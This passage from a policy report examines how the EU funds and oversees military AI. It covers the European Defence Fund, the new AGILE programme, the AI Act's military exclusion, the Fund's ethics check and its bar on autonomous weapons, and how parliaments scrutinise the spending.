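The Fund spends far more. The €1.7 billion that Everts and colleagues report for digital and disruptive projects is nearly a quarter of its budget. This figure covers AI as well as areas such as chips, sensors, cloud computing and biotechnology. Bômont thinks the Fund still neglects quantum computing, high-performance computing and biotechnology.

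The Fund's calls for disruptive technology have their own share of the budget and already had looser rules on consortia. Since December 2025, the Commission has also been able to choose different selection criteria and procedures for each of these calls. The Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026) explains that a further change in the law extends this freedom to all the Fund's calls.

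Smaller companies can also get help from the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), which runs competitions, training for start-ups and research calls within the Fund. Teer and Spatafora describe it as "worth €2 billion in 2025". That cannot be one year's spending, since the whole Fund commits about €1 billion a year. According to the Council's document, EUDIS accounts for about 20% of the Fund's annual commitments, or roughly €200 million.

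### AGILE

The European Commission proposed the Programme for Agile and Rapid Defence Innovation (AGILE) in March 2026. Its *€115 million Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026) lists AI, quantum technology and drones as examples of what the programme could support. Parliament approved the programme on 6 October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). The member states adopted it six days later (EUbusiness, *Final green light for EU's 'AGILE' programme for rapid defence innovation*, 2026).

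AGILE has not yet awarded any money because its budget covers only 2027. Şeker (2026), in *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek*, expects the first call for proposals early that year. AGILE's terms are very different from the Fund's.

| | European Defence Fund | AGILE |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About €7.3 billion for 2021–2027 | €115 million for 2027 |
| Usual applicant | A consortium from at least three countries | A single small or medium-sized company |
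| EU share of costs | From 20% for a system prototype, before bonuses, to 100% for research | Up to 100% |
| Time to a grant | Usually until the end of the year after the call | Four months (target) |
| Companies under the control of non-associated countries | Eligible with guarantees | Not eligible |

AGILE saves time by doing some checks later. A company submits a short summary with its proposal, and the evaluators read the summary first. The Commission can then sign a grant after a preliminary assessment, relying on the company's declaration that it meets the rules. It must finish the full evaluation within four months of the application deadline, and it pays nothing until that evaluation is complete. Most grants will be lump sums, so companies will not have to account for every expense. They can also claim costs from as early as three months before the call closes.

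The ban on foreign control has the same purpose. The Commission's evaluation of the Fund found that checking guarantees from foreign-owned companies took too long, so AGILE does not use guarantees. The Council of the EU expects the ban to exclude few applicants, but it could still hurt some promising ones. Bômont points out that European start-ups struggle to raise enough money at home to grow. A company that sells a controlling stake to an American investor would no longer qualify.

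AGILE would suit the small company with the mine-hunting sonar. The company could apply alone, have the EU pay for its sea trials and avoid waiting two years while three navies negotiated, but it would still need a navy to buy the sonar.

### Is it too little, too slowly?

AGILE's budget is about 1.6% of the Fund's and must also cover administration. The Commission plans to support 20 to 30 projects, and the Greek newspaper Naftemporiki reports that each will receive between €1 million and €5 million. AGILE's budget is tiny compared with the $120–140 billion that Fiott cited in 2020 as the likely cost of modernising and digitalising Europe's armed forces.

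A few million euros can still achieve a lot if the product is drone software or a specialised AI model. AGILE is also a pilot scheme, and the Fund remains available for complex systems that no single country could afford. National governments have bigger budgets. European countries spent about €436 billion on defence in 2025, in 2021 prices, according to Everts and colleagues. Even if AGILE were ten times larger, it would make little difference unless governments spent some of that money on the products it funded.

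The complaint about speed is harder to answer. When the European Commission proposed AGILE, it said success in war now depends on developing and deploying technology "in weeks or months rather than years". Yet it expects AGILE's products to take one to three years to reach armed forces. That would be quick by the Fund's standards, but a Ukrainian drone maker might have changed its drones' design many times by then.

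AGILE is meant to make buying easier, though it does not oblige anyone to buy. Soldiers and large defence companies can take part in tests, and governments can exempt follow-up contracts from the EU's usual defence procurement rules. These measures are probably more useful than a larger grant, because many of the Fund's projects get stuck at the buying stage.

The Commission must report on how many AGILE products find buyers and whether later programmes should copy AGILE's methods. Some of those products may not reach armed forces until 2030, two years after the EU's next long-term budget begins.

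## Which rules and whose oversight apply to military AI that the EU pays for?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Military AI that the Fund pays for must instead meet the conditions in the Fund's regulation, which include an ethics check and a ban on funding certain autonomous weapons. The Commission applies these conditions, and national governments vote on the awards. Parliaments have much less influence, and critics of EU military research think the public has too little control over it.

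### Why the AI Act leaves out armies

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company is responsible. Negotiators agreed on this exclusion in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website.

Lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains each member state's responsibility, and the special character of defence policy. They also considered public international law a more suitable framework for military AI.

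That last argument would be more convincing if international law had detailed rules on AI. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses, and they require governments to check that new weapons are lawful. But each government does its own check, and Clapp (2025) notes in *Defence and artificial intelligence* that there is no unified international framework for military AI. A company that sells software for sorting job applications will therefore have more detailed EU duties on testing and record-keeping than one that sells software for choosing targets.

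The EU has more freedom to set conditions on its own spending. It can refuse to fund a weapon even where it has no power to stop a member state from building it.

### From the army to the police

Suppose a consortium uses a Fund grant to build software that steers drones when an enemy jams their satellite signals. The Act doesn't cover the software while only armed forces use it. A company in the consortium then sells the same software to a police force to help search for missing people.

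Police work is not an excluded purpose, so the Act now applies. According to the full text in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, who has to comply depends on how the police got the software. A company that markets a system for both military and police use must make it comply. If the army lends its drones to the police, the police force must do so. Conversely, a civilian system falls outside the Act while an army uses it for defence.

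The Act may still require little of this product. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and navigation alone probably does not count as a high-risk police use. The text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman shows that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to some products that already have their own EU safety laws, including those in civil aviation. But if the police add software that identifies people by their faces, that software would normally be high-risk, and the Act bans police from using it live in public places except in narrow circumstances.

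The police might also claim that they use the drones for national security, for example against terrorists. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and that other laws may limit the exception. Engineers working on a purely military product also have no reason under the Act to keep the records that a civilian regulator would want, so they may have to reconstruct those records years later. Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher at Vilnius University, told Tech Policy Press that some European companies already both develop military AI and supply law enforcement (*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*).

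The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The delay gives police forces and their suppliers 16 more months.

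### The Fund's ethics check

Every project the Fund supports must comply with EU, national and international law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Applicants first assess the ethical risks themselves. The Commission then screens these assessments with the help of independent experts, and examines a proposal more closely if it raises serious issues. The Commission must reject proposals it finds ethically unacceptable, and can write conditions for sensitive work into the grant agreement.

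Anna Turek, a data-protection lawyer at the European Parliament, wrote *The European Defence Fund* (2024) in a personal capacity for Article 36, an organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. According to the paper, applicants to the fund must state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If software will advise a human decision-maker, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control. The assessment must cover the system's whole life, including its use after development.

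The Commission's guidelines also list principles such as human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability. These closely resemble the guidelines for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published for civilian use in April 2019. On 12 June 2019, the Institute and the Estonian and Finnish governments held a conference in Brussels on AI in defence for about 70 officials, academics and industry representatives. According to the EUISS's report, one view was that many of the civilian guidelines could also apply to the military. Panellists wanted humans to remain "in the loop" so that someone would be accountable, and they worried that developers outside Europe might not build in similar safeguards.

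The conference reached this finding, but the Institute did not adopt it as doctrine. The event was also partly about promoting the technology. The conference report calls for better public communication of AI's military benefits and criticises the "killer robots" label for hiding more ordinary uses.

Some civilian AI principles transfer easily to military use, such as the need to know a system's limitations, which matters as much to an army as to a hospital. Others need rethinking. For example, the Commission asks applicants in its guidelines how they will make the role of AI clear to the people it affects, which makes sense for a medical diagnosis but makes little sense for an air strike.

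ENAAT (2025), a European network against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and says that members of the European Parliament and the European Ombudsman have repeatedly raised concerns about transparency. It adds that the EU excluded no company from the 2021 call under its general financial rules. This is weak evidence by itself, because perhaps no company deserved exclusion. The complaint about self-assessment is stronger, because although applicants know their technology best, they also want the money, and their answers help determine which proposals get a closer look.

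The check may soon have to cover harder cases. In May 2026, negotiators agreed that the Fund could pay for tests in Ukraine, with effect from January 2025. In the text from the Council of the EU, a reference to 24-hour testing under realistic operational conditions replaced an earlier reference to testing on the battlefield.

### The bar on autonomous weapons

The Fund may not support weapons that international law prohibits. Article 10(6) of the regulation also bars money for developing "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" if those weapons choose and attack people. The Fund can still pay for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

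Turek calls this the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The Commission's 2018 proposal was much weaker, mentioning the subject only in its preamble. The European Parliament added a bar on weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The final compromise narrowed the bar to strikes on humans and inserted the word "possibility".

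Those two changes matter because the regulation defines 24 terms, but not "meaningful" control or lethal autonomous weapons. The table applies a plain reading of the text to five hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Does the bar apply? |
|---|---|
| A drone that strikes a person only after an operator approves the target | No |
| A drone that selects and kills people with no way for an operator to intervene | Yes |
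| A swarm whose single operator has a few seconds to cancel each strike on a person | Unclear: the operator can intervene, but may not have time to judge |
| A munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Unclear: the target is a vehicle, but there are people inside |
| A system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | No: it is a defensive countermeasure |

Another difficulty is that a project might develop a component without building any weapon, such as software that recognises vehicles and people in drone footage. A government could later put that software into a weapon that the Fund would have refused to support. The ethics check may pick up this risk, but the funding bar refers to weapons.

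The ban also applies only to what the Fund pays for. Member states can develop such a weapon with their own money, and they decide on exports. The Commission must be notified before a company transfers ownership of a project's results to an owner outside the participating countries, and it can recover the grant if the transfer harms the EU's security interests.

### What parliaments can control

The European Parliament's position is weak because of the type of decision the Commission takes. The Commission adopts work programmes and awards as "implementing acts", on which the committee of national representatives votes. Parliament can veto a "delegated act", but the Fund's regulation uses those only for its indicators and monitoring system. Parliament also votes on the EU's annual budget, and the Court of Auditors examines the accounts. Parliament can therefore influence how much the Fund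 spends and criticise the results, but it cannot decide which projects receive money, such as which of two drone projects to support.

Parliament accepted this arrangement in April 2019 by 328 votes to 231, with 19 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Defence Fund 2021–2027*, 2019). The Greens/EFA group complained in *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019) that the majority had waived scrutiny of the programme's design. The group also took credit for the bar on autonomous weapons, so Parliament did have real influence while the law was under negotiation.

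Fiott studied the problem that year for Parliament's Sub-Committee on Security and Defence. According to the EUISS, he examined how the EU treaties limit Parliament's role and how each national parliament had scrutinised the Fund, then presented the findings to the sub-committee on 25 September 2019 and answered questions about the future of EU defence.

CDE Almería's *The scrutiny of the European Defence Fund by the European Parliament* (2019) summarises Fiott's recommendations. He wanted parliaments to establish what part they would play in evaluating the Fund, since the European Parliament's role as co-legislator gave it an opportunity to do so. He thought the existing meetings between parliaments were inadequate and that the European Parliament needed to keep its defence expertise together. He also urged parliaments to spend less effort on closing the information gap with governments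 and more on debating which military capabilities the EU would need.

The advice on evaluations was practical, because the regulation requires the interim evaluation to cover the ethics procedures. The advice on information was more questionable. A debate about future capabilities may influence the next work programme, but a member of parliament can't judge whether an AI project is safe without information about that project, and even the Commission may lack it.

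National parliaments can oversee the Fund by questioning the ministers whose officials vote on its projects. *The Role of National Parliaments in EU Defense* (Csernatoni and Reykers, 2021) describes why this seldom works well. Some parliaments have no defence committee or no access to classified documents. Members often lack the time and expertise for technical programmes, and voters show little interest, so the work falls to a few enthusiasts, some of whom have links to the defence industry.

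Csernatoni and Reykers recommend that parliaments share information and experts, and that the European Parliament's sub-committee hold regular conferences on particular programmes. This would cost little, but the main existing conference on foreign and defence policy has had fairly low attendance, and more conferences will not help members who have no reason to attend.

Parliament wants stronger oversight as well as a larger European Defence Fund, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The debate now concerns the European Competitiveness Fund, which would take over the European Defence Fund's work after 2027. *Consolidating Commission Executive Power Through the European Competitiveness Fund?* concludes that the proposal would give the Commission a central role with limited accountability. *Towards a Coherent EU Defence Investment Framework* (European Parliament,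 2026), a study for Parliament's budget committee, recommends that Parliament and the Council endorse a small number of defence priorities. That would give elected members some say over the direction of spending without making them judge individual bids.

### Should the EU pay for military research?

Supporters first point to the cost of having 27 separate defence policies. Clapp cites an estimate that poor coordination wastes between €18 billion and €57 billion a year. The estimate covers all defence spending, so the Fund, at about €1 billion a year, could recover only a small part of that money. IRIS's *The European Defence Fund* (2019) points in particular to research, on which governments had spent far less than the 2% of defence spending they agreed on in 2007. Supporters also expect joint projects to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers and to produce common standards, so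 that one country's drones can exchange data with another's.

Raluca Csernatoni, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie Europe, worries about who shaped this policy. In *The EU's Defense Ambitions* (2021), she describes a European "defense technological and industrial complex" of companies, officials, lobby groups and experts. Defence companies were prominent in the groups that advised the EU on research, while citizens' organisations and many parliamentarians were largely absent. Csernatoni says defence cooperation could make the EU more capable, but she wants democratic control to grow along with it.

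The Fund's defenders can reply that governments rather than companies vote on the work programme, and that independent experts help to assess the bids. Companies also need to be involved at some point because they know what they can build. But the regulation directs the search for experts to defence ministries, other public bodies, research institutes, universities, and defence companies and their associations. A rule prohibits conflicts of interest, and the committee of national representatives sees the list of experts, but outsiders cannot check whether the rule works because the names are secret.

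Peace groups such as ENAAT object more broadly to public money feeding the arms trade. Judging by the Commission's figures, the Fund does not seem to have displaced other joint research. Supporters can count that as a success, but it also means that the EU has probably added to the total amount of military research, which is what these critics fear.

The best reply to the peace groups may be that EU money comes with conditions that a national programme need not have, such as an ethics check by an institution outside the country and a bar on certain autonomous weapons. That reply depends on the Commission enforcing the conditions properly, so supporters also have a reason to want more transparency.

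### Civilian innovation money for defence

Outside the Fund, Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, focused only on civilian uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) made an exception, but it was adopted on 19 December 2025, so companies could first benefit from it in 2026.

The exception concerns the European Innovation Council (EIC), which supports risky inventions. Its Accelerator, a scheme for start-ups and smaller companies, can now back dual-use products. A separate scheme for growing companies can invest in critical defence technologies by buying shares, so the EU could own part of a company that makes military AI. The regulation also opens the EU's digital programme to dual-use projects, and its preamble describes planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, as key infrastructure for defence AI.

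Lawmakers justified the change by citing Russia's war and defence start-ups' difficulty in raising money. They called it a "targeted exception" that would not prejudge the next long-term budget. Critics say it confirms a trend that Csernatoni described in 2021, when she wrote that civilian and defence research policies were already deeply entangled. A scientist who objects to weapons work could once avoid it by staying out of the Fund. That is harder when part of Horizon Europe supports both civilian and defence companies, although the rest of the programme keeps its civilian focus.

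The safeguards may differ too. The Fund's bar on autonomous weapons applies to "support from the Fund", so it does not automatically cover EIC money. But an AI product that a company sells to both armies and civilians comes under the AI Act. A start-up with a dual-use drone might therefore face more regulation than a consortium building a purely military one. The Commission must collect data on how the EIC uses the exception, without adding to participants' administrative work.

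### Proposals for common rules

For years, the European Parliament has asked for wider rules. In 2018 it called for an international ban on weapons that can strike without meaningful human control, and in 2022 it urged governments to start negotiating a binding agreement. Clapp reports that a special committee of Parliament also wanted ethical guidelines for defence AI. None of these requests binds the member states. Austria is among the governments that want strict limits, according to the law firm CMS, but other EU countries have argued that special rules for weapons aimed at people are unnecessary or unworkable.

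Turek thinks the Fund's regulation weakens that argument. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. The regulation also resembles the "two-tier" approach favoured by many campaigners, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want the prohibition to cover all autonomous weapons that target people. The Fund's ban on funding is narrower, and refusing to fund a weapon is a much smaller commitment than giving it up.

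If governments agreed on a wider ban, the Fund would have to follow it, because it cannot support weapons that applicable international law prohibits. Turek suggests that, in the meantime, the officials who run the Fund be invited to explain in international talks how they decide whether human control is meaningful. Their answers would help applicants as well as diplomats.
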